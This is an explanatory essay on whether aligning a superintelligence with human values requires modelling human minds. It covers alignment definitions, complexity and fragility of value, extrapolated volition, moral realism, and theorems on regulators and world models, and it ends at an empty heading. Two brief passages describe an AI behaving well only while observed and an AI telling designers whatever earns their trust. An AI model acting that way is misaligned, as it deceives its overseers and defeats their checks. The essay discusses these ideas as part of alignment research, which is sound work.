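# Whether aligning a superintelligence with human values requires modelling human minds

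## What does it mean for a machine to model human minds?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers, or people in general, want it to pursue. Some people argue that a superintelligence could follow human ethics only if it represented how human beings think. They add that such a system would be harder to make safe than one ignorant of people, or impossible to make safe. In the strongest version of the argument, nobody should build it. Most of the words in this argument have more than one meaning, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using them in different senses.

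"Superintelligence" currently has no settled meaning, at least in Washington. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, would apply the word to any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and to any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That could include machines much less capable than one that far exceeds the best humans. Federal agencies use the word even more loosely, so that it may cover a spam filter on a government website. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells them to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, and according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note on the order by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the two terms mean the same thing for now.

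Alignment can mean value alignment, where the system itself acts on human values, or intent alignment, where it tries to do whatever its operators want. If an operator wanted to swindle his neighbour, an intent-aligned system would help him, while a value-aligned one would refuse.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a widely used definition of intent alignment. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and Christiano gave the same definition, under the name intent alignment, on the podcast AXRP (2021). He meant it to describe only motive. If an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator in fact prefers oranges, Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. The blog post *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* gives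 a looser definition, on which an intent-aligned AI is one that behaves as intended. Behaviour is easier to check than motive, but the looser definition includes systems that behave as intended for the wrong reasons, which Christiano's excludes.

Researchers have written a lot about value alignment but have settled less than the volume of work suggests. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 papers, describes two basic questions as still under-examined: what human values are, and whose values an AI should follow.

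### Four grades of human model

A human model is any part of a system that carries information for predicting what people do, think, approve of or want. This definition is deliberately broad. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term for models learned from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, and also for attempts to imitate other parts of human thinking without directly aiming to capture preferences. Because the term covers very different things, it helps to take one case and gradually make the model richer.

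Imagine a program that orders groceries for Martin, a retired man who buys grapefruit every Saturday. His doctor has just put him on a drug that is dangerous to take with grapefruit, and nobody has warned him.

A behavioural model predicts what people do or say without explaining why. For example, a program uses two years of Martin's grocery orders to predict that he will buy grapefruit this Saturday. Acting on that prediction could put him in hospital, even though it is correct.

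A model of approval or preference predicts how Martin will rate a delivery, or which of two deliveries he would choose. This is somewhat better than predicting what he will buy, because people buy things out of habit that they would rather not have. But Martin gives five stars to any basket with grapefruit in it, so he will give five to this one. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish people's actual preferences, which are what they want upon reflection, from procedures for evaluating those preferences, such as approval, or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. They count human models among the procedures, and give the example of a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes. Martin's star ratings are also such a procedure, whereas his actual preference is to stay out of hospital.

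A cognitive model describes the beliefs, desires, reasoning and errors behind what people do. Here the program represents Martin as believing grapefruit is good for his heart, wanting to go on living, and not knowing about the drug. It can then infer that he will ask for the grapefruit but would not if he knew. Psychologists call the human ability to reason this way about other people theory of mind. Whether a machine needs anything like the human version is an open question. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a workshop on theory of mind in AI, raises the question of whether artificial systems can have the advantages of theory of mind without the rest of the human condition, or whether human biases are part of what makes it work.

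An emulation is a copy of a mind's workings detailed enough that it might itself think or feel, though nobody knows how much detail that would take. The program would run a copy of Martin, tell the copy about the drug, and see what it did. The copy might be frightened, whereas a cognitive model can contain the statement that Martin is afraid of hospitals without anything feeling fear. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values* (2019), attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom the similar idea of holding many virtual human minds in a simulation until they agree on how best to present human values.

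These grades do not rank models by accuracy. On ordinary Saturdays, the behavioural model may well predict Martin's basket better than the cognitive one. The cognitive model is useful when something changes that has never changed before, because the program can use it to work out which of Martin's choices would change too.

### Knowing values and acting on them

A system can represent a person's values without being motivated by them, and the reverse is also possible. A telephone swindler may know exactly what Martin fears, whom he trusts and what he hopes for his grandchildren, yet not care about any of it. Christiano's apple-buyer is motivated by what its operator wants but has a poor idea of what that is. Christiano writes that an assistant that knows everything about its operator will make fewer mistakes, but that the knowledge does not make it more aligned.

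*Against Coercion* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which you wake up as a highly intelligent being and your designer tells you to align with a set of values or be destroyed. You fully understand the values. The author would react with fear, anger and above all mistrust, rather than wholehearted identification with the values. The author grants that this reaction comes from human psychology, so the story is weak evidence that an AI would feel resentment. Even so, an AI system that knows the values, and knows what happens to systems that seem not to share them, can behave well under observation whether or not it cares about the values.

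Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI safety, considered in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) whether enough knowledge of people could by itself make a machine friendly. He imagined an entirely passive intelligence that thinks but has no preferences. He did not count on there being a chain of reasoning that would make such a mind friendly, though people would like there to be one. If a system's original code gives it no reason to heed its programmers, then what they tell it is only more sensory data, like the weather. In his design, the programmers therefore supply a starting decision to learn from human judgement, and facts about people help make the system friendly only after that.

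Designers build some human models into a system, while others arise in training without anyone intending them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that many safety methods include human modelling in their basic setup. In value learning, for example, a system infers what people value from evidence such as their choices. They also think a system that learns from human-written text and video is probably much more likely to pick up a human model than one that learns in a computer-generated virtual world. Designers can leave out a human model they would otherwise have built, but to prevent one from arising in training they have to change the training data, which for a system trained on human writing means changing nearly everything about the system.

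### The argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the argument goes like this:

1. What is right by human ethics depends on facts about human minds.
2. A system that acts rightly in new situations needs those facts.
3. Having them means representing human cognition.
4. Such a system is harder, or impossible, to make safe.
5. So governments should prohibit its development.

Yudkowsky's 2001 work already contained something close to the first three steps. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI, including AI far beyond the human level, that benefits humans and does not harm them. He gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. Everyone who hears the story sees at once that this is unfriendly, which he attributed to "internal cognitive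 complexity" that the machine lacks. He wanted to ground the machine's goals in the psychology that nearly all humans share rather than in the programmer's personality. But he drew the opposite conclusion from step 4, treating the modelling of people as the route to safety. He thought that if an AI fully understood that complexity, its design might need no compromises.

Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reversed this eighteen years later. They argued that there are several reasons to be cautious about designs for advanced AI that use human models, and that safety researchers should put more effort into approaches that work well without them. This is the weaker form of step 4, with "harder" in place of "impossible". They said their arguments were not meant to be decisive, and they asked for a research programme. Neither precursor of the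 argument included a call for a ban on these grounds.

The obvious opponents of step 1 are people who believe in objective morality, meaning moral truths that one could prove as facts without assuming any moral claim. Yudkowsky reasoned from that possibility for a year or two before demoting it to one option among several. But objective morality alone isn't enough reason to deny step 1. Even if "suffering is bad" were true for every mind in the universe, a machine would still need to know what makes humans suffer in order to apply it. To deny step 1, a critic has to hold that human minds neither set the moral standard nor matter to its application, and few moral theories imply both.

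Advocates of intent alignment decline the goal in step 2, that a system should act rightly by its own judgment in new situations. Their system has to try to do what its operators want, and the operators supply the ethics. Christiano separates getting an AI to try to do the right thing from finding out which thing is right, and he uses "alignment" only for the first. Such a system still needs some model of humans, because it cannot try to do what its operators ask unless it can tell what they are asking for. People who would confine a powerful system to a narrow technical task, such as proving theorems, decline the same goal and hope to need less human modelling.

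Other critics accept that the system needs facts about what people value but deny step 3, that having these facts means representing human cognition. Turchin and Denkenberger reviewed what 22 authors had written about human values and found that most theories were close to one of two poles. Internalists think values exist inside the brain, independently of any method of learning them. Behaviourists think values appear only in behaviour, such as approval or choice. A thorough behaviourist would say that a model of approval is all anyone could need, because Martin has no values beyond his behaviour for his stars to misrepresent. A more practical objection is that the grocery program doesn't need psychology to save Martin, because a table of drug interactions and a rule against poisoning customers would be enough. That works because somebody thought of poisoning in advance, but people care about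 many other things that nobody will think to write down.

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) defends step 3. It argues that people represent situations differently, and that nobody can compare, contest or act on a value judgement until they can process the representation it rests on. For example, a program that represents only products and prices cannot record that a product would send the user to hospital. On this view, value alignment has to wait until the system can fit its output to the way each user takes things in. The paper accepts that present methods, such as training on human ratings, work where a shared representation is already tacitly in place. A critic can reply that it usually is, and that the exceptions are rare enough to handle one by one.

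Step 4 faces two objections. Anyone who holds Yudkowsky's 2001 view that understanding people makes a system safer rejects even the word "harder". The word "impossible" requires a much stronger argument. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, quotes a reply by Yudkowsky that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible mind design, which a single counterexample would refute. The reply shows how much a proof would have to cover, but it does not supply a counterexample.

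Step 5 moves from danger to prohibition. An opinion piece in Scientific American, written before GPT-5 was released, called for a global pause on frontier AI development on the grounds that alignment can only ever be probabilistic. Yampolskiy agreed with that premise but thought that probabilistic solutions might still be better than nothing. The premise alone does not justify a pause, because aircraft safety is probabilistic too. The argument also needs a claim about how likely failure is and how bad it would be, and some reason to think that a ban would hold. People who accept every earlier step can still reject step 5 because they expect a rival to build the system anyway, or because they place a high value on the benefits that would be lost.

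Someone can also accept step 5 and ignore the rest of the argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, though it faces long odds in Congress and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Sanders says he worries that a machine smarter than human beings could act independently of human control. He and Casar define the systems they would ban by what those systems can do, not by how they represent people, so their case would be unaffected if the argument from human models failed.

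## Can human values be specified without describing human minds?

Yudkowsky and others think that nobody could write down what is right in a page of code that never mentioned people, although "Maximise happiness" looks like a promising first line. They call this view the complexity of value. If somebody could write such a page, the argument would fail at its first step.

They mean complexity in a technical sense. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of characters is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The letters "ab" repeated a million times have very low complexity, because a single line of code can print them. A million random letters have high complexity, because the shortest program almost always has to quote them in full. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, applies the measure to an AI that must act rightly without observing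 people any further after its designers finish it. According to the thesis, such an AI's goal would have to contain a large amount of information, and any short goal would lead to bad outcomes.

The article borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Even if people want freedom only because it makes them happy, as someone might object, an AI whose sole goal was happiness might give them some freedom only while it had very little power. If it could do anything, it would have better ways of producing happiness, such as a very large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, and no further use for freedom.

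The word "happiness" also leaves much unspecified. In an Arbital thought experiment, designers try to explain it to an AI, which first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When they object, it proposes a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulation. Soon the designers are explaining why friendships should be real and what a good friendship is, and none of these answers follows from the earlier ones. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) reaches similar results with other moral theories. An AI told to minimise suffering could painlessly kill everybody. An AI told to satisfy as many desires as possible could rewire people to want only to lie quietly on the ground, which would be easier than building a utopia that satisfies their present desires.

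Some elegant principle that nobody has thought of might still specify human values. Arbital argues against this by counting. Most strings have no short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. There are 2^80 times as many strings of 1,000 bytes as of 990 bytes, so fewer than one in 10^24 of the longer strings can be compressed by even ten bytes. (The article gives a much looser bound of one in 1,024.) The argument is less persuasive because there is no reason to think that human values resemble a typical string. The motions of the planets also looked like a long list of separate facts until Newton explained them with a few laws. The article concedes that it has no general proof against short principles.

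Complexity alone does not establish step 1 either, because a long description, such as a telephone directory, can contain no psychology. Human values are connected with minds because Frankena's list includes pleasure, knowledge, affection and aesthetic experience, which all happen in minds, and because it is difficult to fill in the details without asking what these things are like for people.

### A future with everything except novelty

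In *Value is Fragile*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep doing the same thing. It spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimised experience.

Let v(x) be the value of an experience x, and let the value of a whole future be the sum v(x₁) + v(x₂) + v(x₃) and so on. The sum is largest when every term is as large as possible, so the best plan under this formula is to find the best experience and repeat it for ever. Each repetition could contain love, beauty and laughter, but humans would dislike the sequence, and the formula has no term for how experiences are sequenced.

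A designer who noticed the omission could add a rule against repetition, but the rule would need a lot of detail. *In Praise of Boredom* points out that people are content to breathe and obey the same laws of physics every day, but would not be content to play one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. The designer therefore has to specify which differences count as new, and these are the differences that matter to human beings.

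Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily get bored. Boredom is useful to animals because it makes them explore, but he thinks most goal-maximising minds would explore only while it helped them achieve their goals, and would then exploit the best thing they had found. He gives two other examples in which he thinks leaving out a single value would ruin the future. In one, a mind feels as if it is making discoveries and helping friends but does neither. In the other, a machine makes real discoveries but nobody is conscious to enjoy them, though he doesn't know whether that is possible.

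The harm from omitting one value depends on how values combine. If they add up, only that value's share is lost, but if they multiply, a zero for any one of them makes the total zero. MacAskill (2025) discusses value as a product of factors in *Better Futures*, under the heading "Eutopia is fragile".

### Asking people what they value

Muehlhauser and Helm collect evidence that, if human values form a long list, people could not supply it when asked. In one experiment, men looked at photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The researchers then handed each man a photograph and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give him the one he had rejected. Very few men noticed. The others readily explained why they preferred the face they had just turned down, giving reasons such as the woman's smile when the woman they had chosen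 looked solemn.

Researchers showed the word "walk" to only the right hemisphere of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. He was answering with his left hemisphere, which had not seen the word. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which moral judgements shifted with the smell of fresh bread or a faint bad odour. Psychologists have since had trouble repeating such results, but the case that introspection is unreliable does not depend on them.

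In neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, neuroscientists have found neurons in the primate brain whose firing rates encode how much the animal expects to value each available option. Reading the animal's values off these firing rates isn't simple, because more than one process produces them. A "model-free" process repeats whatever brought a reward before, while a "model-based" one works from a representation of the outcome the animal wants. The rates also shift with what the animal is attending to and what it already owns.

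Some of this evidence shows less than Muehlhauser and Helm want it to. A man can be wrong about why he chose a face and still have simple values, and a complicated mechanism can compute a simple function, as a pocket calculator does when it adds. The evidence does show that a questionnaire won't produce the specification. Muehlhauser and Helm see a better prospect in the model-based process, which may contain a consistent set of values that habit and impulse obscure. In Martin's case, the habit would be the grapefruit every Saturday and the consistent value would be staying alive. But to extract values this way, researchers would have to describe in considerable detail how human minds work.

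### Pointing at people instead

Designers could avoid writing the list of human values by telling the AI where to find it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) explains the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A respects his decision but ignores what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

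The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind applies this to everybody at once. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI acts on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be cautious where a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable, contradict each other, or are too remote for the person to understand now. It should need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

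This makes the designers' specification much shorter than a list of values. They still have to define the procedure for extrapolating, because even a complete record of every human brain would not specify what the AI should do with it. But the AI now has to find out the details of friendship and boredom itself, which requires knowing people extremely well. Yudkowsky writes that the AI might work from a complete readout of a person's brain state or from an approximate model of their mind.

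His second example shows why. Fred decides to kill Steve, explaining that Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The real cause of his decision is hatred, but Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he would be horrified by the decision if his hatred faded. An AI that only predicted what Fred would do or say might conclude that he wants Steve dead. To get the right answer, it needs at least a cognitive model of Fred, and if it ran a full readout of his brain forward, it might be emulating him. It also needs to model how people influence one another, because nobody develops in isolation.

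Arbital states the complexity thesis as the claim that there is no simple "non-meta" solution. This leaves room for meta solutions, among which it counts extrapolated volition and an AI that models what its operators mean. A reader's comment under the article suggests that complexity hardly matters. The commenter argues that even if everybody were sure that all they wanted was as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular definition of diamond, so they would want an indirect method anyway. The reply is that complexity still matters for small jobs, since it might be hard to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without it going on to fill the galaxy with pink cars.

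Muehlhauser and Helm favour extrapolation, but they list many unsolved problems, including which procedure to use, whose values to include, how far different people's values would converge, and whether a computer could carry out the extrapolation without doing unacceptable harm. They hope that extrapolated values would be simpler than present ones, with the accidents of evolution and culture removed. If so, the final specification might be short, but the designers would find out which short specification was right only after something had done the extrapolation.

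### How much information do human values hold?

The forum post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* roughly estimates that complexity at between 10^8 and 10^12 bytes (100 megabytes to a terabyte), which it notes would fit on a USB stick.

The estimate comes from several comparisons. In principle, a large enough computer could simulate human beings from about ten gigabytes of data, mostly the genomes of humans and their crops, and study the simulated people until it had worked out their values. So human values can't contain more information than that, apart from what comes from history and culture. But an AI might have far too little computing power to unpack values from a genome, so the author also estimates the information in a more usable form. A library with a hundred textbooks on each of a hundred subjects, from medicine to sociology, would come to between a hundred gigabytes and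 a terabyte if each book had a thousand pages. At the low end, about twenty such books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine should be enough to look after one species of animal, and the author guesses that parents learn roughly a hundred megabytes about raising children. The author admits that animals in zoos don't have a great life, so the low figure is closer to the information needed to keep humanity alive than to what is needed to give people what they value.

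A commenter on the post replies that the useful quantity is the complexity of human values relative to a snapshot of the internet, which is much lower than their complexity on its own. Computer scientists write this relative complexity as K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. For example, a program that prints *Hamlet* without any input has to contain the play in some form, but a program given the internet snapshot only needs to contain the play's location in it.

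The commenter is probably right about the size. Designers who train a system on human writing do not have to supply the psychology themselves. But the internet describes human minds extensively, so a system that finds human values there is relying on other people's descriptions of human minds. The designers must also separate those values from everything else on the internet, including advice on how to swindle people. Arbital lists this as an unsolved problem. Nobody knows a simple rule that would take in observations of people and return what they truly value.

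### How close is close enough?

Yudkowsky has compared human values to a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to someone who is 90 per cent like your friend. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* doubts that values are like this. Medicine and parenting consist of a few essentials and many details, and most parents get plenty of the details wrong without ruining their children. However, parents do not search through every possible childhood for the one that best fits their idea of a good childhood, as a superintelligence might.

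Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study this kind of search in a mathematical model. A function f gives each possible state of the world its value to humans, and a function g gives its value to the AI. The designers cannot make g identical to f, but their training guarantees that g passes some test of similarity to f, and they then deploy the AI. As its optimising power grows, probability concentrates on the states that g ranks highest. The paper calls g catastrophic if, as that power grows without limit, expected human value falls to the lowest level available, whatever the initial probabilities and whatever method of optimisation the AI uses.

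In the simplest version, the world has a finite set X of states, values run from 0 to 1, and the AI's values g pass the test if they differ from human values f on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans regard some states as better than others but none as perfect, a catastrophic g can pass whenever the test tolerates even one wrong state (β ≥ 1/|X|). In the paper's example, an AI controls two railway switches. Humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1.0, so it causes one. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and one error is still enough. The test is somewhat safer if humans regard m of the states as perfect and their values take at least three levels, because a catastrophic AI then has to be wrong about all m states and one more.

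In a continuous world, strict testing doesn't help. Here g passes if the probability that it differs from f by more than α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic g exists for every f, however small α and β are. Roughly, they take f and add a very thin spike at the worst state. The resulting g matches f almost everywhere, but its highest point is the spike, so a powerful enough optimiser will bring about the worst state.

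The third version is closest to Yudkowsky's picture. Human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or novelty, and more of any one of them is better if the others stay the same. The AI cares about every attribute on the list but may trade them off differently. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which getting more of one attribute requires giving up some of another. There is an objective g that includes every attribute but drives human value down to η or below when the AI optimizes it if and only if humans value some point on the frontier at η or less. For example, an AI running a restaurant might care about both the number of meals and how much customers enjoy them, yet serve as many meals as possible and let enjoyment fall to nothing. Even a complete version of Frankena's list would therefore need to specify how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

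These theorems prove that catastrophic functions exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems do not show how often training would produce one. They do not consider the function with the spike particularly natural, and they expect that under a strict test the most natural functions would be well aligned. To calculate the risk, they would need a probability distribution over the functions that training might produce. Learning systems seem to favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the programming language used to describe them.

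The theorems also assume unlimited optimisation. The paper suggests an alternative, the quantiliser, which picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the single best. In a railway with twenty switches and one wrongly valued setting, an AI that picked from its top one per cent would choose that setting about once in ten thousand times. All of this applies equally whether the AI arrived at g by modelling human minds or by working from a list.

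### Moral truths that do not depend on minds

All these proposals judge the future by human standards. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that there are no other standards to use. He writes that people need a criterion for what counts as an improvement on present human morals, and that this criterion is physically present only in human brains. Some moral realists would disagree, because they think moral truths hold regardless of what anyone feels about them. Muehlhauser and Helm don't choose between this kind of realism and its rivals, which include the view that all moral talk is systematically mistaken.

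If these realists are right, a superintelligence might work out what is right by reasoning, as it would a proof, though it would still need facts about people to apply the result. But reasoning might not lead it to the right answer. Arbital contrasts ethics with factual reasoning, which has a small core of preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. Because of this core, a species that evolved to find fruit trees could eventually discover general relativity. The article holds that ethics has no such core. If an AI began producing correct moral answers for no apparent reason, its designers should suspect that it had learned to say whatever made them trust it. A realist can fairly reply that this assumes the point in dispute, and the article itself concedes that the complexity thesis can't be settled without first settling some metaethics.

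Realism also implies that humans might hate the moral truths, since those truths don't depend on human minds. Perhaps the best possible universe is full of identical tiny minds in permanent bliss. An AI that built it would be doing the right thing, but it would not be following human ethics, which is what step 1 is about.

The opposing view is that moral properties are response-dependent, so an act is wrong if suitable people in suitable conditions would disapprove of it, much as a joke is funny if it amuses people. Nobody could work out from first principles which jokes humans find funny, and on this view a superintelligence could not work out human morality that way either. As with extrapolated volition, it is hard to say whose responses count as suitable and how far to idealise them. Another objection is that right and wrong would change whenever people's responses did, and a superintelligence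 could change those responses. A defender can answer that people's present responses set the standard, but then has to explain how morality could ever improve. Even if response-dependence is true, it supports only step 1, because an AI might still learn people's responses from their behaviour alone.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to get from reasoning to ethics without settling this dispute. He argues that even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program. The designers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because all the people and paper had been turned into clips. An AI with a goal of any complexity must therefore learn what its goal is. David Hume's philosophy suggests that it can't, because an AI that corrects its final goal must be using some further standard, and that standard was its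 real goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, meaning how well the AI's possible goals and beliefs fit together, which is too formal to be a goal itself.

Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but she knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. A coherent agent treats its future selves as partners. Petersen argues that for software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant, or between a past self and the people who designed it. An AI that is learning its goal should therefore take into account its designers' intentions,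 and then other people's, because the designers' goals were not sharply separate from other people's goals. He suggests that making all these goals cohere simply is ethical reasoning.

He puts the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical in this way at about 30 per cent, and accepts that his argument does not apply to a goal simple enough to need no learning. Even that estimate seems generous. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has pointed out that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be coherent. The weakest step in the argument is from cooperating with future selves to cooperating with designers. An AI has a reason to cooperate with its future selves because they can carry out its present goals, but its designers' intentions are in the past and cannot help achieve those goals. Similarly, people who learn that natural selection shaped them to reproduce do not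 feel obliged to have as many children as possible.

Even if Petersen is right, the AI still has to consider human minds, because his paperclip maker becomes friendly by working out why people would or would not want more paperclips.

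## Must any highly capable system model people anyway?

Even a superintelligence with a fixed goal unrelated to ethics, such as making paperclips, might have to model human minds, because people could help it or switch it off. If a system must model people just to be highly capable, then making it ethical does not add that requirement.

Not everybody accepts that intelligence needs models. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it sensed, without any internal description of its surroundings. Engineers have since trained many "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without anyone building a model into them, and some can handle a wide range of tasks. But an agent can also learn a model that nobody gave it, and two well-known theorems, published 55 years apart, seem to show that it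 must.

### The good regulator theorem

The older theorem comes from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). A regulator is anything that acts to keep outcomes steady. In one of the paper's examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The bird's angle and the wind are disturbances, the bird and the gun make up the system S, the hunter's brain is the regulator R, and Z is the outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes become more varied. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

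According to the theorem, the actions of the simplest optimal regulator are a function of the system's state, so that R = h(S). To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two actions lead to different outcomes. It could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common, so it was not optimal. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. It therefore follows a rule that assigns one action to each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

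A shop that never stocks grapefruit keeps Martin from buying it there, whatever he believes or wants. The shop does the same thing in every situation, but a constant rule is still a rule, so the shop is a model of Martin by the 1970 definition. Most people would not call it one. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) objects to the opposite extreme, where a regulator that receives the complete state of the system and simply repeats it back also counts as a model. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, so the regulator never has to work anything out. Low entropy also isn't the same as success, since the outcomes have zero entropy when a hunter misses every bird.

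Conant and Ashby themselves wrote that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is unnecessarily complex, and that "model" had so many definitions that one could make almost any claim true by choosing among them. Researchers have nevertheless cited their paper more than 1,700 times, according to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*.

Wentworth repairs the theorem by making the regulator remember things. His regulator is like a hotel concierge who reads a guest's letter in the morning and can keep only a short note about it. In the afternoon, a second message tells her whether the guest needs dinner, a doctor or a taxi. Wentworth assumes that the possible requests vary enough that any difference in what she learned about the guest would change her best choice for at least one of them. He proves that the shortest note that always lets her choose best contains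 exactly the probabilities she should assign to the facts about the guest, given the letter, which makes it a model in the ordinary sense. If she only ever had to book taxis, she could write a much shorter note.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changes what it means to have one. The paper considers an agent that can stay within an acceptable set of states indefinitely, as a thermostat does when it holds a room between 19 and 25 degrees. It proves that an observer can always describe such an agent consistently as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its senses. However, different observers might choose different descriptions. The beliefs can also be trivial, so an observer could describe the shop as having a belief about Martin that rules nothing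 out.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A shop can manage without knowing anything because it has only one job. The argument in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) requires an agent that can pursue a great many goals.

Their environment has a finite number of states and a finite number of actions, with at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, it reaches state s' with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees which state it is in, and every state can be reached from every other. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of these probabilities with a known limit on its error. Other writers use the term more loosely. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that it has come to cover anything from programs that generate video to rules for choosing actions.

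The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A sequence of n such goals, which the agent must achieve in order, has depth n. The agent achieves a composite goal if it completes any one of several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

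The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ = 0.1, its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 90 per cent of the best possible agent's. So if the best agent would achieve such a goal half the time, this one must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent was trained or whether it is rational.

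They prove that the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions given a goal and what has happened so far, determines an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ))).

Suppose the environment contains a person who accepts a proposal half the time, so P = 0.5, and the agent has δ = 0.1. At depth n = 11, the error is at most about 0.24, so the estimate could be anywhere from roughly a quarter to three-quarters. The maximum error falls to about 0.07 at n = 101 and 0.02 at n = 1,001. A large enough depth can compensate for frequent failure, since an agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent and still have an error of at most about 0.07 at n = 1,001.

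To recover the estimate, an investigator makes the agent choose between two incompatible goals. For example, she might tell it to press a red or blue button and then make the proposal ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the person accepts at most r times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the person accepts more than r times. A good agent presses blue when r is 0, because at least one acceptance is almost certain, and red when r is 10, because more than ten acceptances are impossible. It switches from blue to red at some value of r in between.

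The person in the example has a 38 per cent chance of accepting at most four times and a 62 per cent chance of accepting at most five times, so the best possible agent switches to red at r = 5. From this, the investigator can infer that the person accepts about half of all proposals, without having met them. An agent with δ = 0.1 must also switch there, because the wrong button would give it only about 61 per cent of the best chance of success. An agent with δ = 0.4 could switch at four, five or six, so a higher failure rate makes the estimate less accurate. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state, the investigator gets the whole model without looking inside the agent.

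Richens and colleagues tried this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests that the result does not require an agent to be competent at every goal, though a person is much more complicated than this environment.

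### Which agents need a model of people

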